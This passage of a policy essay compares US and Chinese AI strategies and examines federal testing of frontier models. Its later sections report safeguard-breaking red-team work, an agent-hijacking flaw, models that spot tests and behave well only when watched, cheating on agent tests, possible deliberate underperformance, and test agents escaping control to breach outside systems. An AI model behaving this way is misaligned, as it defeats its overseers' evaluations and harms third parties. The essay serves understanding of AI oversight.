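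Luck also changes the effect of information. When a race is very decisive, publishing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private, because close rivals discover how close they are. When it is less decisive, publication is safer, because states that find themselves far apart compete less. The switch comes at m = 6 in one set of simulations. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each state then benefits less from its own caution.

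The dispute about whether the AI race has a finish line is partly about how much a small lead matters. It matters little if rivals can always catch up, but it might matter a great deal if AI begins to speed up its own development.

These models don't let companies respond to one another over time, as real ones can. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, they slow to the pace of safety research without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

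*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same three zones in a simpler game, where two players each commit to safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is the only stable outcome when its maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, and safe development is the only stable outcome when that risk is above about 92%. When people played the race, those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often.

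Competing companies can restrain themselves, but only if they believe the danger is serious and can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, as American companies often do. If the government could verify what each company had built, the companies might find it easier to slow down.

People who cite these models sometimes overestimate how much they reveal about the American lead. The models explain why a race may be dangerous, but in most of them, cutting corners makes a racer more likely to win. They don't cover neglecting security against theft, which is the one form of corner-cutting that directly threatens the lead. A company that neglects security moves faster at first, but a rival may later steal its AI model.

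For other kinds of safety, slowing the race could lose the United States its lead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies passing through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. They take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and they assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which many people would reject. But a rule that delayed only American companies by 51 months would far more than erase a half-year lead. Someone who accepts Gan's estimate of the danger might still support that delay, or might want China to accept the same rule, but their goal would be to reduce the danger rather than to stay ahead.

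### Would the government do better?

Even if the market falls short, a government might not do better. The racers in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model are states, and they cut corners for the same reasons companies do. Closer federal involvement in the industry could reduce rivalry among American companies but intensify rivalry with China.

Mitch and colleagues looked at seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies and industry bodies set them up in the belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. That establishes a precedent, though a regulator's belief in a market failure is weak proof of one. The study also warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. (Buchanan was one of its peer reviewers, so it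 is not wholly independent support for his essay.)

*The AI Grand Bargain* itself gives several reasons to doubt that the government can help. It describes a government that takes years to approve a power line and drives away the scientists the industry needs. The Biden administration hired hundreds of AI experts, but many of them, including many of the top technical staff, have since left or been fired. Buchanan and Collins conclude that Washington must rebuild its expertise, and they concede that it can help only the industries it understands deeply, which do not yet include AI. It knows much more about foreign spies, so it could start sharing that knowledge with the companies while it learns about the models.

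## Does a state-led system have the advantage?

The forecast that China will wear down the American lead depends on state backing being an advantage in this kind of contest. China is an awkward example of that advantage, because private companies build its best models and the government has not been able to get them enough chips or money.

### How China runs AI

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its newer programme, "AI Plus", focuses mostly on using AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) covers six fields, including industry, scientific research and public administration. It calls for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It is hard to know how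 much actual use these targets would reflect, because a phone with an AI assistant might count even if its owner never opens the assistant.

These goals don't require China to have the world's best model. In testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese officials are not aiming for *artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and care more about cheap and efficient models, wide adoption, and robots. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about general intelligence, so the companies and the government may have different goals.

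Much of the state's money goes through *guidance funds*. A government provides the first capital and sets the priorities, and professional managers choose the investments, often alongside private investors. The RAND study *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) counts more than 2,100 such funds in 2024, up from fewer than 100 ten years earlier. By 2025 governments and their partners had committed more than 13 trillion yuan (about $1.8 trillion) to the funds, which had invested only about half of it. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* gives a lower total, 7.7 trillion yuan, and estimates that nearly a quarter of the funds' capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms.

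The best-known guidance fund, the "Big Fund", supports chipmaking. It raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 200 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $95 billion altogether. The sums set aside for AI companies are much smaller. Cao (2025), in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, describes a state fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). By Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned in April 2026 to spend $650 billion that year, a rate at which they would spend the equivalent of that fund in under five days. A newer national venture capital fund could reach $138 billion, but it must also cover robotics and other technologies.

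Chinese cities also give companies vouchers for compute. One development zone in Beijing refunds 30 percent of what a firm spends on renting compute, up to 20 million yuan, according to Lawfare. The zone's annual budget is 100 million yuan, enough to pay five firms the maximum. Hangzhou spends 250 million yuan a year on a similar scheme, and in January 2026 eight ministries included vouchers in national guidance on AI in manufacturing. Such a scheme could keep a small start-up going, but it would cover very little of the budget of a company training a frontier model.

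The state also wants influence over the companies. It has bought "golden shares" in ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. These are stakes of 1 or 2 percent that carry special rights, such as a veto or a board seat. Under a policy called *military-civil fusion*, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the 2010s, companies and universities are supposed to share technology, staff and suppliers with the armed forces. This gives the armed forces a claim on civilian AI, but it is hard to tell how much they benefit, because most results are not public.

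Still, officials don't design the models. DiPippo and colleagues describe a division of labour in which Beijing reserves heavy and security-sensitive industries for state-owned companies and leaves fast-moving fields such as AI to private ones. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot is a start-up with private investors, and Alibaba made its money in online shopping. These companies have less to spend than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese start-ups have even less, and American export controls keep the best chips from all of these companies. *How China Builds AI Power*, an account of a panel held by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the Chinese system as structured competition among firms, cities and laboratories rather than central planning.

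*Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), RAND's main study of the subject, finds that private innovation has produced most of the growth in Chinese AI, and that state support for research, talent and compute has made the industry more competitive. But the state has also wasted scarce chips by giving them to the wrong companies, and even massive support has trouble making up for the chips that China can't buy. Chan and colleagues expect China to remain at least a "close second" to the United States. On their account, state support strengthens an industry that was already strong, which is less than people usually mean when they say that state direction is winning the race.

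### An approval before launch

China also regulates generative AI. Since August 2023, to offer the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing models, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer.

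China's rules are much closer to licensing than anything in American law, but they mostly serve a different purpose from American testing because the regulator's chief concern is political content. A model that declines to discuss the Communist Party's legitimacy can pass even if it is good at breaking into computers. Chan notes that tests by CAISI and others found Chinese models weaker than American ones at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

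*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Beijing has moved between prioritizing control and prioritizing growth since 2017, depending on how it judged its technology and its economy. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier while getting approval for their public services, so rules don't necessarily cripple an AI industry. The rules may still be part of why Chinese companies are behind, but nobody has separated their effect from the much larger effect of the chip shortage.

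### How much of American AI is private?

The United States government also intervenes in the market. For decades before machine learning was very profitable, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department's research agency funded academic work on it. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel by converting $8.9 billion of grants that it had promised but not yet paid. The Defense Department also buys from AI companies, and in July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

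American Affairs describes the two countries as near opposites in where the state intervenes. China regulates algorithms and subsidises data centres, whereas the United States hesitates to regulate algorithms and puts many legal obstacles in the way of building. This is broadly fair, though much American building also gets public money through the tax system.

Both countries subsidize their companies, but China does so on a larger scale. The OECD's *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026) estimates that Chinese firms received three to eight times as much in subsidies as their competitors in rich countries between 2005 and 2024. Much of this came as cheap loans from state-linked banks, while the United States relied more on tax breaks. These figures cover large firms in 15 industrial sectors such as cars, ships and solar power, so they don't measure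 support for AI companies like Moonshot.

Both countries have private companies building models, and both governments subsidise chips, so comparing the two is a weak test of whether a state-led system works better than a market-led one. If China caught up, the cause might be public spending, but it might also be China's engineers, fierce competition among its private companies, or access to American models' outputs.

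### Solar panels, phone networks and drones

Older industries offer a longer record, and in some of them state backing plainly helped China to take the market. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every stage of making solar panels, after investing over $50 billion in new plants since 2011. Local governments offered cheap land and state banks offered cheap credit. Factories learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, so support that made them bigger also made them more competitive. (Much of the early demand came from Germany, which subsidised the buyers.)

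Huawei has about 30 percent of worldwide telecoms equipment sales. A 2019 *Wall Street Journal* review estimated that it had received up to $75 billion in state support, mostly credit and tax breaks. Huawei disputed that account, and a credit line is worth much less to a company than a grant of the same size. DJI, a private Chinese company, makes most of the world's consumer drones, and analysts usually put its share at 70 percent or more. There is no reliable total for its public support. DJI benefited from being in Shenzhen, where it could get almost any electronic part within a day or two.

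The OECD estimates that, across industries, subsidies account for about 22 percent of the market share that expanding firms gained over the past two decades, and 60 percent for Chinese firms. Gong (2026) rejects that conclusion in *Innovation, Market Drive China's Industrial Competitiveness, not Subsidies*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, and credits innovation and the market. Both can be partly right, because even by the OECD's estimate, 40 percent of the Chinese gains came from something other than subsidies.

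A larger market share also doesn't mean better technology. DiPippo and colleagues report that the same OECD analysis found no significant gains in productivity or profits from the subsidies. They also cite a 2025 International Monetary Fund study that found China's industrial policy had steered resources to the wrong places and lowered the country's output by up to 2 percent. A government can help its companies dominate an industry and still leave the country poorer than it would have been, though some governments would accept that loss for a strategic technology.

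### When the planners were wrong

The closest precedent for a state-led AI race is Japan's Fifth Generation project. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought the country's computer makers together to build machines that would reason by logic and understand ordinary language. It spent more than $400 million over ten years. The researchers built working parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Ordinary computers had become fast and cheap by then, and the approach to AI that eventually succeeded relied on learning from data instead of rules of logic. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

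The project committed a whole industry's research effort to one idea about how AI would work. American investors also lost money on logic-based AI in the 1980s, but no ministry had told them all to invest in it.

Soviet computing is a more extreme case. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, and to give up most of their own designs. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next family. The political scientist Joseph Nye estimated that the Soviet Union had 50,000 personal computers at the end of the 1980s, against 30 million in the United States. Estimates vary, but all show a large gap. Western export restrictions also held the Soviet industry back, so planning doesn't explain the whole gap.

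China's chip funds have wasted a lot of money. Investigators looking into the Big Fund in 2022 accused senior managers of embezzlement and of steering billions to favoured firms. Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker that had attracted large public investments, collapsed without bringing a chip to market. DiPippo and colleagues trace some of the waste to the way local guidance funds work. Many must invest in their own city or province, even if it has no good chip company. They typically last six or seven years, but a company developing difficult hardware may need 12 to 15. More than half of the local funds made start-ups promise to buy back their shares if they missed a target, which made the investment more like a loan.

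The chip funds have had successes as well as failures. The Big Fund reported a 125 percent return on its first round of investments by 2019. Before 2023, Nvidia alone held at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market, but in 2025 Chinese-made chips held nearly 41 percent. American export controls explain part of that change, because they removed the strongest competitor. But Chinese buyers still needed alternatives, which the funds had helped finance.

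### The Pentagon's first chips

In 1958 and 1959, engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. The companies paid for that work themselves, although the chip industry is a favourite American example of an industry the state helped create. The army and the air force were funding other ways to shrink electronics at the time, but those did not succeed.

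The military and NASA then became the first customers for integrated circuits. The circuits cost far too much for a radio or an office machine, but a missile or a moon rocket had to be light, almost regardless of cost. According to figures compiled by the economist John Tilton, the government bought every integrated circuit that American firms sold in 1962. By 1968 its share had fallen to 37 percent, and the average price had dropped from $50 to $2.33. Government orders let the manufacturers grow until ordinary businesses could afford their products.

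Both sides can use this case. Washington chose badly when it decided which technology to develop, but did well when it specified what it needed and paid whoever could supply it. The case therefore supports government purchasing more than government planning. It applies less well to frontier AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI already have plenty of paying customers. To repeat the success, a government would have to find something the market doesn't yet buy, such as tamper-resistant chips or unusually secure data centres.

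### What if spreading AI matters more?

All of these cases are about which country makes a technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that is usually the wrong thing to watch. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studies *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry. He argues that a country gains most of its power from these technologies as they spread through the wider economy and raise productivity over several decades. The more common view is that a country gains power by dominating the new industry and collecting its profits.

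How far a technology spreads depends on what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools, training and professional standards that produce many competent engineers. Installing a technology in every factory takes many such engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States got more out of new ways of making machines because it trained so many mechanical engineers.

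Japan in the 1980s is the example closest to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of Ding's book, recounts how Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and how many people expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. According to Ding, American businesses made wider use of computers because they could hire from a much larger pool of software engineers.

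Ding concludes that the United States is currently better placed than China to build the skills AI requires, and he told The Wire China that it is better at spreading key technologies in general. The Institute for Security and Technology's panel, however, started from the premise that diffusion is China's greatest strength. "AI Plus" looks like the kind of programme Ding's theory supports, but it is only a year old and its targets are for numbers of devices. There is some evidence that Chinese models are spreading abroad. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports that they made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, but concedes that a download is not yet a product or a sale. Ding's theory is about productivity, and neither country's figures yet show which is gaining more productivity from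 AI.

If he is right, both sides of the American argument would have to reconsider their positions. Those who want a larger federal role would have to prioritise technical colleges and the training of ordinary engineers over helping a few frontier companies. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, draws that lesson from the book and adds that no country can monopolise such a technology. A stolen model would also be a smaller loss, since the thief would still need businesses able to use it.

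The theory that thousands of companies matter more than one national project supports free-market advocates' position, but it weakens their warning that any delay would let China win. If the contest lasts for decades, a few weeks of testing before a model's release can hardly decide it, and businesses may adopt a tested model sooner than an untested one.

Ding's theory applies least well to the dangers that worry security officials. A hostile intelligence service doesn't need a nation of trained engineers to break into a power company with a stolen model. And if AI began to speed up its own development, the country that invented it might benefit without waiting decades. Steam and electricity couldn't improve themselves, so there is no historical precedent for this.

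### How much can these cases prove?

Half a dozen cases over sixty years is a small sample, and people chose them because of how they turned out. Solar panels come up often in discussions of Chinese industrial policy because China succeeded there. A fair test would list everything a government had backed and count how often the backing worked. DiPippo and colleagues explain that this is difficult in China because local governments and unlisted companies publish little. They add that Beijing often increases its support for industries that are already doing well. Some of the successes may therefore have needed the state much less than it appears.

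Judgments of state-led systems can also depend on the year in which they are made. Japanese companies held about half of the world's semiconductor market in 1988, and an American observer could reasonably have concluded then that Japan's planners knew something American officials didn't. Ten years later, Japan's planning seemed to be an example to avoid.

Most of the successes are in manufacturing, where a subsidy for a larger factory tends to lower the cost of each panel or drone. A trained model costs almost nothing to copy. The hard part is discovering how to make a better one, and the Fifth Generation project shows how badly officials can guess. But AI also needs chips, power stations and data centres, which are much more like solar panels. Judging by the record, the Chinese state is more likely to succeed at producing cheap hardware than at choosing the right research. Since the shortage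 of chips holds Chinese developers back most, success with hardware alone could still narrow the American lead.

Beijing is trying to suppress the domestic rivalry that helped its manufacturers succeed, and may weaken them as a result. DiPippo and colleagues point out that rivalry between cities and companies made Chinese manufacturers fast and cheap, though it also led to the duplicated factories and price wars that officials now call waste. If the central government succeeds in suppressing this rivalry, China's system will be more state-led than it was when those manufacturers won their markets.

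## What does federal testing of frontier models do?

China's internet regulator checks chatbots before launch mainly for political content. American testers check whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon, and they have no power to stop a release. They can only report what they find to the developer, who may repair the model's safeguards, and to the officials and network defenders who have to prepare for what the model can do. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if the government learns something the developer didn't know or tells someone the developer wouldn't have told.

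### What can a government learn that a company can't?

Developers know their own models better than any official does and run their own tests for dangerous abilities, but they often know much less about the dangers. If a model describes part of a nuclear weapon, someone has to judge whether the description is correct, and most people who can do that hold a security clearance. Anthropic's work with the Department of Energy on nuclear knowledge was a way to address this problem.

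The government's advantage is smaller in other fields. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, knows a great deal about how foreign spies break into computers, but so do private security firms. Much of the relevant biology is published, and a company can hire a virologist to judge the model's answers.

A government can also compare developers' models. OpenAI can't examine a model that Anthropic hasn't released, but CAISI can run the same test on both companies' models. If two companies' models gain a new hacking ability within a few weeks of each other, other developers' models will probably gain it soon too. Banks and hospitals would then have less time to prepare than either company could have estimated from its own model alone.

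A company that tests its own model also lacks independence, because it has a financial interest in the result. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation firms as a check, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the companies can limit what those firms see and stop using them. A federal tester doesn't depend on company fees, but it needs the company's consent as long as testing is voluntary, and it answers to politicians who have their own views about AI.

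### Agreements with five companies

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, test their models. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The Department of Commerce gave the renamed center a wide range of tasks, including working with the intelligence agencies on tests and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

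Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month, counting from the first agreements. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow CAISI to work in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

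CAISI changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, officially becoming CAISSI, after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as before. The center leads the government's unclassified evaluations and focuses on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

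### How a test works

The developer first gives the testers access to the model, often a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model with its safeguards on will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. The testers need to know, because a criminal may find a way around the safeguards, and a thief who copies the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

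Testers then measure what the model can do. For hacking, they often use *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". These are easy to score, but each one tests a single skill. A real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines, so testers also build simulated networks, called *cyber ranges*.

Chemistry and biology are harder to test, because testers can't let a model help make a nerve agent to see whether it works. They mostly ask models questions and try to estimate *uplift*, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one such test, DualChem, which the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI. Experts chose 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out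 a synthesis. Scale gave them to about 30 frontier models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly.

Those scores are weak evidence about weapons, because a person can have the right written answer and still fail in the laboratory. More usefully, Scale found that models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and then answered it anyway. Scale expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

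Scale's policy chief also argues that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely shared ones. His company makes such tests and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro support it.

The testers next examine the safeguards by trying to get dangerous answers from a model that is supposed to withhold them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK AISI team doing this work took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This time is more informative than a pass or a fail because a developer can check whether the safeguards on its next version take longer to break.

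Finally, the testers report the problems they found, and the developer tries to fix them and tells the testers what it did. Better safeguards don't change what the model is capable of, so they protect the public from customers who misuse the model but do little about someone who has stolen it.

### What have the tests found?

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI was working with OpenAI at the same time and sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic described similar work with both institutes that month. One of the institutes' attacks evaded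 Anthropic's safeguards so broadly that the company redesigned part of the system instead of patching it.

Both accounts come from companies that wanted to look cooperative, although neither had much reason to invent flaws in its own product. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the more recent reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have passed on its discoveries privately, particularly if they were classified.

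The best-documented test of an American model is also British. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The testers then gave Mythos ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network that they later used for Kimi K3. Mythos completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack three times. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which was built around industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the failure is weak evidence that it couldn't attack the equipment.

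A month later UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is not much evidence of progress on its own, since two equally capable models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence because no model had done so before.

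UK AISI has twice had to revise its estimate of how quickly the best models are improving at hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that their ability was doubling every eight months, and by February every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it is unclear whether they mark a new trend or a single jump.

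These results could be too low or too high. The testers limited each attempt on the networks to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker who let it run longer might get further. But the networks had no defenders, which could make the results too high, and the later test of Kimi K3 had the same weakness. UK AISI plans to build defended networks, partly because the undefended ones will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, models released a year after a test is designed will be almost six times as capable as the ones it was designed for.

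The tests don't seem to have changed what Anthropic did with Mythos, which it had already decided not to release generally. They were valuable because a tester with no stake in the sales confirmed that the model's ability was real. Until then, outsiders had little way to tell whether Anthropic was calling its own product too dangerous to sell as a form of advertising.

### The order of June 2026

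Trump had been due to sign an earlier version of his testing order in May, but he called off the signing, saying he didn't want the government to slow down innovation. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30, as the lobbying firm BGR explains in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some of his officials had publicly discussed an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before companies may sell them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* notes that both the draft and the signed order rule this out.

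The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary scheme with the developers. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting several other officials. Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who will get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

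The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Some news reports describe the period as 30 days before release, which readers could take to mean public release. The government is meant to get the model first, then selected defenders, then everyone else. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find and check software flaws and distribute the patches. If the scheme works as designed, a model that is good at finding flaws will help repair some of them before criminals can use the model.

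The White House text states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also sets no consequence for a bad test result, so a developer whose model turns out to be extremely dangerous keeps the same legal right to release it.

The text has two other gaps. Its benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not reach the threshold. The text also never mentions CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that defends civilian government networks) in charge of the scheme, and they consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, among other bodies.

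### The framework that companies could not photograph

The White House showed companies the finished scheme in early August but didn't publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The models must stay in highly secure environments during the review, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

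The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. That leaves out nearly all the leading Chinese models, which CAISI tests separately once they are public. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said a voluntary American scheme was never the right tool for them, since it works on companies that want the government's goodwill. The exclusion makes less sense for American developers. A company that plans to publish its weights has the strongest reason to test beforehand, because it can't take them back if later tests turn out badly.

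At least one important model, GPT-6 Astra, has gone through the process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted it and that the review was "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results, or even say that a review took place.

### When companies test alone

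In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was testing, and they hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. By early August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during safety tests (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told FedScoop that the Hugging Face breach underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission. The breach undermines the argument that companies can handle testing without help. But a federal review shortly before release would not have prevented it, because it happened during OpenAI's own test. And a government laboratory takes much the same risk when it runs a skilled hacking model with its safeguards removed.

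The breach is better evidence for common rules for anyone who runs such tests. In October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume, and notify the government. The August framework has no process for telling the public about such incidents, according to Axios, so the public still depends on what the companies choose to disclose.

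### Is a month enough?

Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests. UK AISI needed only hours to get past one set of safeguards. But thirty days is probably too short to design a new test for an ability nobody expected, and Mythos's results suggest that testers who can spend more on computing will find more. CAISI's agreements partly make up for the short testing period by allowing tests after release, when a developer can still restrict a closed model or add safeguards.

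The timing of the 30 days may matter more than the length. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This lets testers examine the product that customers will get, with its final safeguards. But Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release. In that time an employee could misuse the model, a spy could steal it, or its agents could escape from a test.

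The June order allows earlier testing because it lets developers approach the government about models under development, and CAISI has evaluated unreleased models. A company could submit an early version for tests of its abilities and the finished version for tests of its safeguards. The company would have to agree to an extra round of testing and let officials see its work before it knows how well the model performs.

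Another difficulty, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. This is most serious for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass them and still behave badly in real use. Tests of ability are harder to game, because the model would have to do badly on purpose. CAISI's research blog also describes models cheating in tests of AI agents, which may make them look more capable than they are.

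Testers can make tests more realistic and read the full record of what a model did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older tests of a flight-booking agent would only check whether it booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake it made along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

These problems make a failed attack much less informative than a successful one. A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have run out of tokens, had poor instructions or held back. A government would therefore be wrong to treat a failed attack as proof that a model is safe, and the test itself can't correct that mistake.

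### A small office with a large job

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios may differ because Transformer used a higher figure for CAISI's budget, such as the $15 million reported by the Institute for Progress (IFP). Both ratios would then put UK AISI's budget between $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, so Transformer's staff ratio implies that CAISI has about 30.

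IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do the AI readiness work the Action Plan assigned it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much in a little over an hour, according to figures they gave in April. Cost is not really the obstacle. Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because he couldn't yet know what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the amendment, and OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the center.

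Money alone wouldn't give CAISI stable leadership. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or tone down the center's findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. With more money and less independence, CAISI would be better at finding problems but less credible when it reported none.

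The NSA can make up for some of CAISI's weakness because it has far more people and knows a great deal about hacking. But the NSA helps much less with biology and chemistry, and relying on it means outsiders can check less of the testing.

### Does testing have to be secret?

There are good reasons to keep some of the testing secret. A published test stops measuring ability once developers have trained their models on it, and criminals could use a list of the most dangerous things a model can do. The order therefore classifies the process for measuring hacking ability, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too.

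The order doesn't classify the framework, which sets out who submits what to whom, but the White House kept it private. An official told Axios that the administration didn't have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

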